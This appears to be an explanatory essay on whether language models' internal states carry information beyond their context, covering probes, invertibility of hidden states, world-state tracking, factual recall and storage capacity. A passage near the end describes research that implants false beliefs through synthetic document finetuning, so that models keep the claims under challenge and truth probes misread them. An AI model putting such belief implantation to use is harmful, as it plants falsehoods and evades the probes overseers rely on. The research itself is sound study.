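# Whether language models' internal states carry information about the world beyond their context

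## What is an internal state, and what does it mean for it to carry information?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers, called its internal states, and some of these correlate with facts about the world. Researchers disagree about what these correlations show. They may come from the text the model is processing or from its earlier training, and some would appear even in an untrained network. Even a strong correlation doesn't establish that the model represents the fact or knows it.

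### From text to internal states

The model cuts text into tokens, which are often words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The context is everything the model receives in one run: the instructions from whoever set it up, the conversation so far, any documents retrieved by a search, and the results of other tools. The weights are the numbers that determine what the model does with a context. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights on an enormous body of text until the model predicts the next token well. After training, the weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

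The context passes through a stack of layers. In each layer of a transformer, the standard design, attention moves information between token positions, and a small network called the multi-layer perceptron processes each position separately (*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026). Both add their output to the vector already at that position, so a change made at one layer carries forward to every later layer. These vectors are the activations, or internal states. There is one for every layer at every position, so a model with 40 layers and a context of 1,000 tokens computes 40,000 of them.

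Most language models process text strictly from left to right. The vector at a given position therefore depends only on the tokens up to that point, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains. Experimenters often use the vector at the last token because only it can depend on the whole context.

Nothing so far involves chance. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, describe the state as a deterministic function of the preceding text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, write the weights into the function as well. With S for the state, C for the context and θ for the weights:

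S = f(C; θ)

The same context and the same weights give the same state, apart from rounding differences between computers. Sampling introduces randomness only after the state has been computed. The model uses the last state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then either takes the most likely token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). The software adds the chosen token to the context, and the next step begins. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that rounding differences between hardware set-ups could shift one model's accuracy by up to 9% even under greedy decoding. This noise is unrelated to the facts a text is about, so it adds no information about them.

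### Information in bits

Information theory starts from uncertainty. The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), is the average surprise at learning its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A die has log₂ 6, about 2.6 bits, an example that the philosopher Fred Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, uses to introduce the idea. The mutual information of two variables is the amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other:

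I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates this with smoke and fire, to which we add invented numbers. Suppose a fire burns in a valley on half of all days, so the entropy of "fire or no fire" is 1 bit. Smoke is visible on 90% of days with a fire and 10% of days without one. The chance of fire is then 90% if an observer sees smoke and 10% if not. Either way, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the smoke carries about 0.53 bits of information about the fire. If smoke and fire were independent, the smoke would carry no information about the fire.

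Mutual information is an average over a range of cases, and it is zero for anything that doesn't vary across them. Paris is the capital of France in every context, so that fact on its own has zero entropy, and no state can carry information about it. A claim that internal states carry information about geography needs a variable that changes from case to case, such as the latitude of the city named in the context. The result depends partly on which range of cases the researcher chooses.

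Under Dretske's stricter definition, a signal carries the information that something is true only if the signal, together with what the receiver already knows, makes it certain. The smoke in the valley fails this test because one smoky day in ten has no fire. Dretske also required the correlation to come from a lawful dependence, which rules out coincidence. Experiments on language models use the looser statistical notion, in which a state carries information about a fact if it reduces uncertainty about that fact at all.

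Often the useful question is what Y adds for someone who already has a third thing, Z. That is the conditional mutual information:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z)

If a watchman telephones a village whenever he sees smoke, and has no other evidence of fire, his call carries information about the fire for a villager indoors. It adds no information for a villager who is already looking at the smoke, because the call depends only on the smoke, so I(fire; call | smoke) = 0. The correlation between calls and fires is the same in both cases.

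### Probes and their baselines

Researchers train a probe because they can't calculate the mutual information between a fact and an internal state by counting cases. The state is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers and rarely takes the same value twice. In the method that *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes, researchers collect contexts for which they already know some property, run the model on them with its weights frozen, and store the activations. They then train a second, much smaller model to predict the property from the activations alone. This is often a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the activation by a coefficient and adds up the results.

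Researchers should judge a probe by its score on held-out items, which are examples they did not use to train it. A probe with thousands of coefficients and only a few hundred training examples can fit almost any set of labels by chance, but it will then usually score poorly on held-out items.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a linear probe that takes a model's internal state at the last token of a programming task, before the model has written any code, and predicts whether its first attempt will pass. The probe scored 0.881 on held-out tasks, averaged over 50 random splits of the tasks. This score is the chance that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing would get 0.5. Prompt length alone, with no internal state, gets 0.657, which is about two fifths of the way from guessing to the probe's score.

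A baseline applies the same test to something that lacks the supposed ability. Belinkov asks what to make of a probe that scores 87.8, which is impossible to judge without knowing what a baseline would score. The simplest baseline is to guess the most common answer every time. Static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector regardless of the surrounding text, show how much of the score comes from the words alone. Researchers also probe a copy of the network with random weights, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which such copies yield respectable results.

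Another worry is that the probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the internal state. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) tests for this by giving every word type a random label and training the probe on those labels. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by memorising them, and the gap between its scores on the real and random tasks (its selectivity) indicates how far to trust it. Linear probes were fairly selective. More powerful probes can memorise more, and *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a strong enough probe can recover any property that can be computed from the input. When a linear probe fails, however, the information may still be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. A probe therefore measures usable information, which is the part of the mutual information that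 a probe of its power can extract.

### Carrying, representing, knowing

People discussing language models often conflate three increasingly strong claims: that a state carries information about a fact, that it represents the fact, and that the system knows the fact.

A tree stump with twelve rings carries information about the tree's age. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* treats the rings as a case of natural meaning, which holds only under normal conditions and cannot be false. If the tree adds no ring in a harsh year, a forester who counts the rings will get its age wrong, but the rings are not false. Thoughts and sentences, however, can be about something and still be false, as "Colleen has measles" is when Colleen is well. A theory of representation has to allow for this kind of error, called misrepresentation.

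A thermometer is a harder case, because people do call a faulty one wrong. Dretske points out that a working thermometer carries information about the room it hangs in, since it would not read 72°F unless that room were at 72°F. It carries no information about a neighbour's room that happens to be equally warm. If the thermometer sticks, its reading is wrong only by the standard of the people who built it and use it, and nobody supposes that the thermometer believes anything about the room.

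Whether a state represents something depends on use as well as error. Yetman observes that a street map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it but does not represent the ink, because nothing the map's owner does with it depends on that information. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* reports a similar example from 2026 experiments. On trials where the model chose a wrong answer from about fifty candidates, a linear probe on the final layer still picked out the right one 73.9% of the time in one set-up, compared with about 2% by chance. Chance is a weak baseline, so this figure may somewhat overstate how much information the state carries. But if even part of the result holds, the model had information available that did not steer its answer.

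Knowledge requires still more, since Dretske defines it as belief caused by information. Someone who sees Jimmy come through the door, and therefore believes that Jimmy is home, has a true belief. But if it could just as well have been Jimmy's identical twin, the observer does not know that Jimmy is home, because what he saw did not settle which brother it was. The thermometer has no knowledge because it has no beliefs for the information to cause.

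These distinctions matter to debates about machine minds, because arguments that a model believes, feels or refers to something usually start from what information its internal states carry. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, report internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. Representing the concept of an emotion is different from having the emotion, since a novelist can write about fear without being afraid. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers what it would take to log a system's beliefs and desires from its internal workings, and connects the project to theories of the physical conditions for having such attitudes. Probe scores do not establish those conditions. Yetman argues that language models have representations,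 but stays neutral on whether these concern the world or only text, and on whether they amount to belief or knowledge.

### Two questions in one

The claim that a model's internal states carry information about the world beyond their context can mean two things. It can mean that a state holds more information about the world than the text given to the model does, or that the state would have been different if the world had been different and the text the same.

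Whether a state adds information to its context depends on what the reader already knows. Suppose a probe can recover "Nile" from the state a model produces for the context "Name the river that runs through Cairo". A reader who didn't know the answer could learn it from the state but not from the text alone, while a reader who knew it would learn nothing new. Dretske's definition of information allows for this difference because it includes what the receiver already knows. In his example, learning that a chess piece is not on a particular square reveals its position only to a player who has already narrowed it down to that square and one other. In a language model, the weights serve as this background knowledge.

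The answer to the counterfactual question depends on what we hold fixed, though not on the reader. If the Nile had run elsewhere, atlases and encyclopedias would have described another course, so the training text would have been different, and very likely the weights too. The same seven words could then have produced a different state, which is impossible if we hold the weights fixed. Dretske noticed that every measurement of information takes some conditions for granted, and he called these channel conditions. Someone using a voltmeter, for example, assumes that its spring has not weakened. Whether to count a model's training as a channel condition is a choice, and the answer to the counterfactual question depends on it.

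For many facts, the choice makes no difference. Suppose someone types "My cat is asleep on the sofa." The cat may be asleep, or it may have left for the kitchen a minute ago. The model's internal state is the same in both cases, because the tokens are the same and training ended long before the cat lay down. The state can still carry information about the cat, because people usually tell the truth about such things, but all of that information reaches the model through the sentence.

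## How much do the states learn about the world from the conversation?

The sentence about the sleeping cat is an example of a general limit. With the weights fixed, an internal state cannot carry more information about the world than the context does. The states come very close to this limit.

### The limit

Let W be a fact that varies, such as whether it is raining in Leeds. The model's internal state S depends on W only through the context C, so someone who already has the context learns nothing more about W from the state: I(W;S|C) = 0.

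The information that the context and the state jointly carry about W can be added up in either order, starting with the context or starting with the state:

I(W;C) + I(W;S|C) = I(W;S) + I(W;C|S)

Since I(W;S|C) is zero and I(W;C|S) cannot be negative, it follows that

I(W;S) ≤ I(W;C)

This is the data processing inequality. The shortfall, if there is one, is I(W;C|S), the information about the world that someone who has only the state could still learn from the context.

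Suppose it rains in Leeds on half of all days, and a user who is right 90% of the time tells the model whether it is raining. As in the smoke and fire example, which has the same numbers, the report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the rain. The model's state can carry no more than that, however large the model is. In the long run, a probe that predicts the weather from the state can be right at most 90% of the time, although one that predicts the user's report could be right every time.

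More context can raise the limit. If the user also mentions that the gutters are overflowing, the context carries more information about the rain, even if the user wasn't trying to describe the weather. The model's own writing, such as reasoning it writes before answering, doesn't raise the limit, because the new tokens depend only on the earlier context and on chance.

The inequality applies to mutual information, not usable information, which processing can increase. A list of chess moves determines where every piece ends up, but a reader who can only compute weighted sums would struggle to find the white bishop from the list and could easily find it from a diagram of the final position. For this reason, a linear probe can do much better on a model's states than on the words of the context. The argument also holds the weights fixed, so it leaves out facts that could have changed the training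 text, such as the course of the Nile.

### Almost nothing is lost

A state could in principle carry far less information about W than the limit allows. But Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, for practically any setting of the weights, the function from contexts to last-token states is injective, meaning that two different contexts give two different states. This holds even though attention blends vectors from many positions and other steps rescale them, which looks as if it should discard a lot of information. When the function is injective, the state determines the context, so I(W;C|S) is zero and the state carries exactly as much information about W as the context does, which is 0.53 bits in the Leeds example.

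The proof takes two different contexts and treats the distance between their last-token states as a function of the weights. A transformer combines smooth operations such as multiplication and exponentials, which makes this function real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly near any point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve drawn on paper has no area. One setting of the weights that separates the two contexts is enough to rule out the first case. If the contexts differ at an early token, for example, Nikolaou and colleagues set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to that token.

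The weights that make the two contexts collide therefore take up no volume in the space of possible weights, so a network with random starting weights has zero probability of having them. There are only finitely many contexts up to a given length, so the probability that at least one pair of them collides is also zero. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a step of gradient descent, the standard training method, cannot flatten a region with volume into a set without any, so the probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of training steps.

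They also looked for collisions in six existing models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code, and compared the last-token states of about 5 billion pairs. No two states matched at any layer. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, while the threshold for a collision was one millionth. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, and found no collisions among 343 billion pairs per model. These tests cover a tiny share of the possible pairs, since one of the smaller models has 34 billion pairs of single-token prompts alone.

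If states determine their contexts, it should be possible to recover the text from the states. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the states at every position in one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It keeps that token and finds each later one in the same way. On GPT-2 Small, an early language model, SIPIT recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took about 65 minutes. A tenth of the prompts were random strings of tokens, so SIPIT cannot have succeeded just by guessing plausible English.

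*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* describes another method, which adjusts a continuous vector until it reproduces the state and then looks for the nearest real token. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, also with GPT-2 Small. With twice as many search steps and a list of candidate tokens five times as long, it recovered 97.5%. Most of the errors were common function words, whose vectors lie close to many others. SIPIT recovered every prompt in the study's comparison of the two methods, so these errors probably come from the search and not from missing information. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a company storing its users' internal states is in effect storing their text.

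The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove that certain different inputs give last-token states that are arbitrarily close together. Low-precision number formats can erase the remaining difference, so the model has to treat both inputs alike and makes mistakes in counting and copying. This is compatible with the theorem, because the states would still differ if the computer stored enough digits. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no collisions at full precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits, but a small number at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they rounded the weights to 4 bits, probably because the activations kept more digits.

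The size of a single state also limits how much of a long context it can record. A state of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each holds at most 65,536 bits. If each token can be any of 128,000, it takes about 17 bits to record, so one such state cannot distinguish all sequences longer than about 3,900 tokens. Ordinary prose is more predictable and needs fewer bits per token, but many contexts are far longer than that. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) similarly argues that a single neuron with limited precision cannot store a whole input, so the computation has to be spread over the tokens. The states at all positions together do not have this fixed limit, because each new token adds another state.

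The proof also requires the activation functions, the simple non-linear functions inside each layer, to be smooth. This excludes ReLU, a popular older function with a sharp corner, but Nikolaou and colleagues report that the functions in modern language models qualify. Von Strauss points out that the proof also doesn't cover some common training practices, including clipping large gradients and updating the weights at low precision. For models trained in these ways, the evidence for injectivity comes mainly from the collision tests.

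### From the words to the situation

The theorem would hold even if a state stored only the words. SIPIT can recover the words from such a state, but only by running the model again for each guess. Probes can test whether a state also makes the situation the words describe easy to read.

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) was an early attempt to measure how much information language models' states gain from a text, using BART and T5. One set of texts listed the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The texts implied the final contents but never stated them. A linear probe on T5's states got 75.5% of the beakers right, compared with 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed. It got every beaker in a text right only 14.3% of the time, compared with 0% for assuming no change. On texts from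 a simple adventure game, the probe recovered the complete situation 53.8% of the time, compared with 9.7% for assuming no change.

Li and colleagues then tested whether the model used this information. They used two texts, one in which someone empties beaker A and one in which someone empties beaker B. Neither text described both beakers as empty. In the states for the first text, they replaced the vectors for beaker B with those from the second text. After the swap, 75.4% of the instructions T5 generated made sense if both beakers were empty, up from 37.9% and 29.1% with the two original sets of states. The model was therefore using the vectors from which the probe had decoded the beakers' contents.

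BART and T5 process their input in both directions, so the vectors for a beaker's first description can reflect instructions that come later. Most current models work from left to right and cannot do this. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested such models on texts in which objects move between seven boxes. Each text ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the". At its last token, linear probes on CodeLlama-13B detected whether an object was in the named box with nearly 90% accuracy (chance was about 50%). Probes for each object's location, regardless of which box was named, stayed below 30% (chance was about 12%).

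Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant statements once the question shows which box matters, rather than keeping a running record of all the boxes. If the theorem holds for this model, different arrangements of the other boxes still produce different states at the last token, but a linear probe cannot recover most of the objects' locations from them. The shortcut also leads to mistakes. When an object is removed, a signal in the model suppresses it everywhere, and the researchers used this finding to predict errors that the model then made.

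Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, extended probing from single properties to whole statements. Their texts described two people, giving each a country, an occupation and a favourite food. Probes on the middle layer of Tulu-2-13b, a model based on Meta's Llama 2, detected the names, countries, occupations and foods at each token. These probes could detect Carol, Samuel, Italy and Japan, but not who lived in which country. To find how the model links a person to a country, the researchers erased the link from the states and measured which changes restored the right answers. Changes along 50 of the 5,120 directions were enough. When the researchers swapped two people's vectors along these directions, the model swapped their countries in its answers. The full method, called propositional probes, assigns each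 country, occupation and food to the name that matches it best along the same directions.

The researchers built the probes using only simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and their Spanish translations. They compared the results with the answers the model gave when asked directly. The scores below measure overlap with the true list of statements, calculated as the number of statements in both lists divided by the number in either.

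| Text and setting | Model's answers | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences, after "Always answer the opposite." | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Short stories, after the same instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

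The probes' score on the template sentences fell to 0.33 with fifty random directions instead, so the method depends on finding the right directions.

In the last three settings, the states stayed closer to the text than the answers did. This is less surprising when the model was instructed to answer the opposite, because it needs the right answer to give its opposite. The Spanish result is more informative, because Feng and colleagues had trained the model itself to give wrong answers. It is also less clear, because the probes recovered the complete list of statements for only 9% of the texts. Another test used texts that gave people's genders and occupations, some of them against stereotype. The probes were less biased than the model's answers but still somewhat biased, which suggests that stereotypes affect both the states and how the model uses them.

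Real conversations are messier than these texts. In *PRAGWORLD*, a benchmark presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues made small changes to dialogues and asked yes-or-no questions about them. In one dialogue, a speaker's reply about whether Noah left oranges in the garage changes from "he didn't" to "he did". On the hand-written part of the benchmark, the best models answered correctly for both the original dialogue and all its altered versions only 49% of the time. This measure is strict, because a single mistake counts as failure. One of the two best models, Phi-3.5-mini, answered 78.6% of the original questions and 74.1% of the altered ones correctly, so the changes lowered its accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points.

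These results come from the models' answers rather than from probes, so a mistake does not show that the state lacked the information. Vashistha and colleagues found that switching off the multi-layer perceptron in certain single layers of Phi-3.5-mini made it more accurate, so at least some of the mistakes seem to arise in how the model processes the dialogue. All ten models were small or old by late-2026 standards, so the results may not carry over to current ones.

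These experiments all measure how well the states match the text. Feng and colleagues generated their statements about Carol and Samuel at random, and the beakers were fictional too, so a state that records them perfectly carries no information about any real person or object. When a text does concern the real world, its states match reality only as far as the text is true. In the Leeds example, a state could record every report perfectly and still be wrong about the weather one day in ten. Texts that contradict something the model learned in training are a separate matter.

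### Searches, tools and images

A model that can look things up can learn more than the user tells it. Suppose it queries a weather station in Leeds that is right 99% of the time and whose errors are independent of the user's. Once the reading is in the context, it and the user's report together carry about 0.94 bits of information about the rain, up from 0.53. The limit on how much information the state can carry about the rain rises by the same amount. The inequality still holds because the state is still a function of the context, which now has a second connection to the weather.

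The model's states may determine which search it runs, but until the result arrives, they carry no more information about the rain than the user's report did. The result also has to add something to that report. If the search returns only a post in which the same user repeats the report, the model has more text but no more information about the weather. A page that was accurate last week may provide little information about today's weather.

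Images are also part of the context, because a model that accepts them turns them into vectors and processes these alongside the vectors for the text. A live photograph of a street in Leeds can show that it is raining there without anyone reporting it, but an old photograph, or one of a different city, can mislead. The model's state cannot carry more information about the street than the picture and the text together. It may carry less, since Nikolaou and colleagues leave open whether their theorem extends to models that process images.

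## What does training add that the conversation does not supply?

A model can continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris" even though the prompt doesn't name the city. The name comes from the weights, so the world affects the internal state through training as well as through the prompt. The world affects what people write, training on that writing changes the weights, and the weights affect the state the model computes from a given prompt.

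### The same prompt in different worlds

Suppose the government of country X once tossed a coin to decide whether its capital would be Northport or Southport. Atlases and newspapers have named the winner ever since, and a company has trained a language model on them. Someone then types "The capital of X is". These words would be the same whichever city had won, so they carry no information about the toss.

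Once training ends, the model's state for this prompt is constant too. It would stay the same if the government moved to the other city tomorrow, so for this one model, the state carries 0 bits of information about the capital.

The answer changes if we compare the models that the company would have trained in the two possible worlds. They receive the same prompt but have different weights, so their states can differ. Suppose that training leaves a state matching the true capital 95% of the time, and a state matching the other city 5% of the time, perhaps because the training text rarely mentioned X. An observer who doesn't know which city won starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. After seeing the state, the observer has much less:

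H(W|S,C) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

I(W;S|C) ≈ 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits

An untrained network gives 0 bits, because its random weights are independent of the coin. Its state would match the true capital only half the time.

This is a textbook calculation with an invented error rate, not a published result about language models. It also simplifies the states, because two real training runs would produce vectors that differ in thousands of ways unrelated to the capital, and an observer would need to work out which differences matter.

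The figure of 0 bits for the trained model means that its state would not respond if the world changed now. The figure of 0.71 bits is how much someone could learn about the world from the state of a model trained in it. With θ for the weights, I(W;S|C,θ) = 0, but I(W;S|C) can be positive. The data processing limit still applies when the weights vary, so the state can carry no more information about the capital than the training text did.

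### How a fact gets from the weights into the state

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave an influential account of this process in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, which studied two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", completed with "Apple". They then switched off parts of the computation and measured the effect on the answer.

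Most names take up several tokens, so the model first has to combine them. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) found that one model's tokenizer split 97% of the names in a collection of places and historical figures. In the early layers, attention gathers the pieces at the name's last token.

The model then adds attributes to the vector at that position. Geva and colleagues applied the model's output step to this vector to rank the vocabulary, and counted how many of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. In the upper layers, nearly half did. When they instead averaged the fixed vectors of the name's tokens, the share was only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of these words entered the state during processing. The early multi-layer perceptrons contributed the most. For "Iron Man", the top words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and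 "Stark". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, they included "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok", so some of what the weights add is only loosely associated with the subject.

Finally, information about the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token of the prompt, where attention extracts the matching attribute from the name's vector. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%.

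In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis on 17 models. They found that the early multi-layer perceptrons mattered most for recalling facts in the GPT and Llama families, but early attention mattered more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. The evidence for Qwen is mixed. One method of disabling the attention layers had little effect, but a stronger method, which set the layers' output to zero, supported the conclusion.

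Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers are necessary. For 2,000 prompts per model, they copied the name's vector at one layer into all later layers, which prevented further processing of the name. On average, the model still gave the right answer when they did this from about layer 5 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and about layer 8 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. The attribute is therefore available quite early, but computing it usually took several layers. In 33% of cases for Llama and 79% for Qwen, the computation skipped layers in between.

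In more than 80% of cases, a different set of layers, usually deeper in the network, also produced the same answer. Hochman and colleagues could activate these backup routes by intervening, but they don't know whether the models use them in ordinary runs. Either way, it is too simple to say that a fact is stored in one place in the weights.

### How much the weights can hold

Estimates of how much a model can store depend on what counts as stored. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, with randomly chosen birth dates, birthplaces, universities, subjects and employers. Because they had generated the facts, they knew how many bits each one contained and could use the models' accuracy to calculate the least information the weights must hold. After the models had seen each fact 1,000 times, that minimum was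 about 2 bits per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights).

Specifying the attributes of one of these people takes about 47 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter, a model needs about 23 parameters per person, not counting names. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They count knowledge that can be extracted flexibly, for example by asking for someone's birthday, not just word-for-word repetition.

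That figure was measured under favourable conditions. It fell to 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Adding a marker to every useful passage, like a website's name at the top of a page, reduced this loss to a factor of 2.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that language models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. They started from the mutual information between the training data and the trained model, which, like the coin-toss calculation, treats the weights as something that could have turned out differently. But they had only one dataset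 and one model in each case, so they instead measured how many bits the model's predictions save when used to compress the data.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. The estimates measure different abilities, since reciting a random string is different from answering a question about a person. In a third experiment, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained small transformers on random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The figure depends on the training set-up as well as the size of the model.

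All these figures are tiny compared with the amount of training text. Morris and colleagues give the example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 7 terabytes of text. They tested only smaller models, but if 3.6 bits per parameter holds at this size, the weights can store 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of the text's size on disk. Text can't be compressed nearly that much without loss, so the weights must leave out most of the detail.

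What a model retains from training depends heavily on repetition. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well models recall scholarly references and found that accuracy rises with model size and with how often the topic appears in training text. For the rarest topics, models fabricated references that followed a template. In the coin-toss example, the match might exceed 95% for a country that thousands of documents discuss, but it could be close to 50% for an obscure village, in which case the state would carry almost no information.

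### Changing the training text

Researchers can test what training adds by changing the training text and keeping the prompt the same. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this in *Believe It or Not*, using a method called synthetic document finetuning. For each of 24 false claims, they had another model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. They then continued training Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that cakes should be baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

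A model could learn to repeat such a claim without using it for anything else, so Slocum and colleagues tested the trained models with prompts that did not mention it. They asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial kitchen, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The models generally answered as though the claim were true. The effect typically appeared after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. It was weaker for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

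The models also kept agreeing with most of the claims when challenged. Telling them that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense lowered their agreement only slightly. Letting Qwen3-32B reason for up to 1,200 tokens also made little difference. In one case, the model's reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but the model still settled on 450°F, which suggests that the new training had not erased the old fact.

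The internal states changed as well as the answers. Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate true from false statements on general topics, then applied them to the implanted claims. For most claims, the probes classified the false version as true and the true version as false. A more demanding test, on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, used probes trained to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all the claims about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events.

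So the states for most implanted claims still differ from those for genuine facts. This doesn't necessarily mean the model has stored the claims as false. For example, the synthetic documents contained more words of surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected traces of that style.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, come closer to the thought experiment's comparison because they put the same claim in the prompts of differently trained models. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents asserting one false claim. They read the models' internal states with the Jacobian lens, a method that translates vectors from the middle layers into words, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared.

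These words appeared when the original model received a false claim, and when a trained copy received one that was not in its documents. When a copy received the false claim it had been trained on, they appeared no more than for true facts. The result was similar when the researchers looked only at the states computed while the model processed the prompt, before it wrote an answer. The same prompt therefore produced different states depending on the training text.

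These experiments still differ from the thought experiment. The models had already learned the facts before the researchers gave them thousands of documents contradicting those facts, whereas a model from a different world would have learned only that world's version. The experiments also leave out the first step, in which the world shapes the text, because the researchers changed only the documents and cakes still bake at 350°F.

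### Facts the model doesn't state

A model's answers can understate what training has added to its internal states. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared the two in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' makers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model.

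They pair each right answer with each wrong one and measure how often the right one gets the higher score. One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. It had two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. Scoring the answers by the probability that Gemma would write them put the right one ahead in three pairs. Scoring them by asking Gemma whether each was true put it ahead in five, and a linear probe on Gemma's internal states did so in all eight.

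Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other questions, and it beat every score based on the model's output probabilities for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its average advantage over the best of those scores was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

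This is evidence of recognition more than recall. The researchers put each candidate answer into the context and probed the resulting state, so the model did not have to produce the answer itself. The state for the question alone may carry less information. But the text of a question and a candidate answer is not enough to determine whether the answer is correct, so the information that distinguished right answers from wrong ones must have come largely from training. Whether this information counts as "hidden knowledge", as Gekhman and colleagues call it, depends on what knowledge requires. Their definition leaves out related facts, such as whether a model that picks Paris as the capital of France also places Paris in France.

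Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the correct answer wherever it was missing from the list, so a large part of the information was useful only when they supplied the answer.

### Inherited errors and the training cut-off

Training on a falsehood can change a model's internal state just as training on a fact does. If atlas makers in both coin-toss worlds had copied "Northport" from the same mistaken source, the states would be the same in both and carry no information about the capital. The model might still give "Northport" a very high probability.

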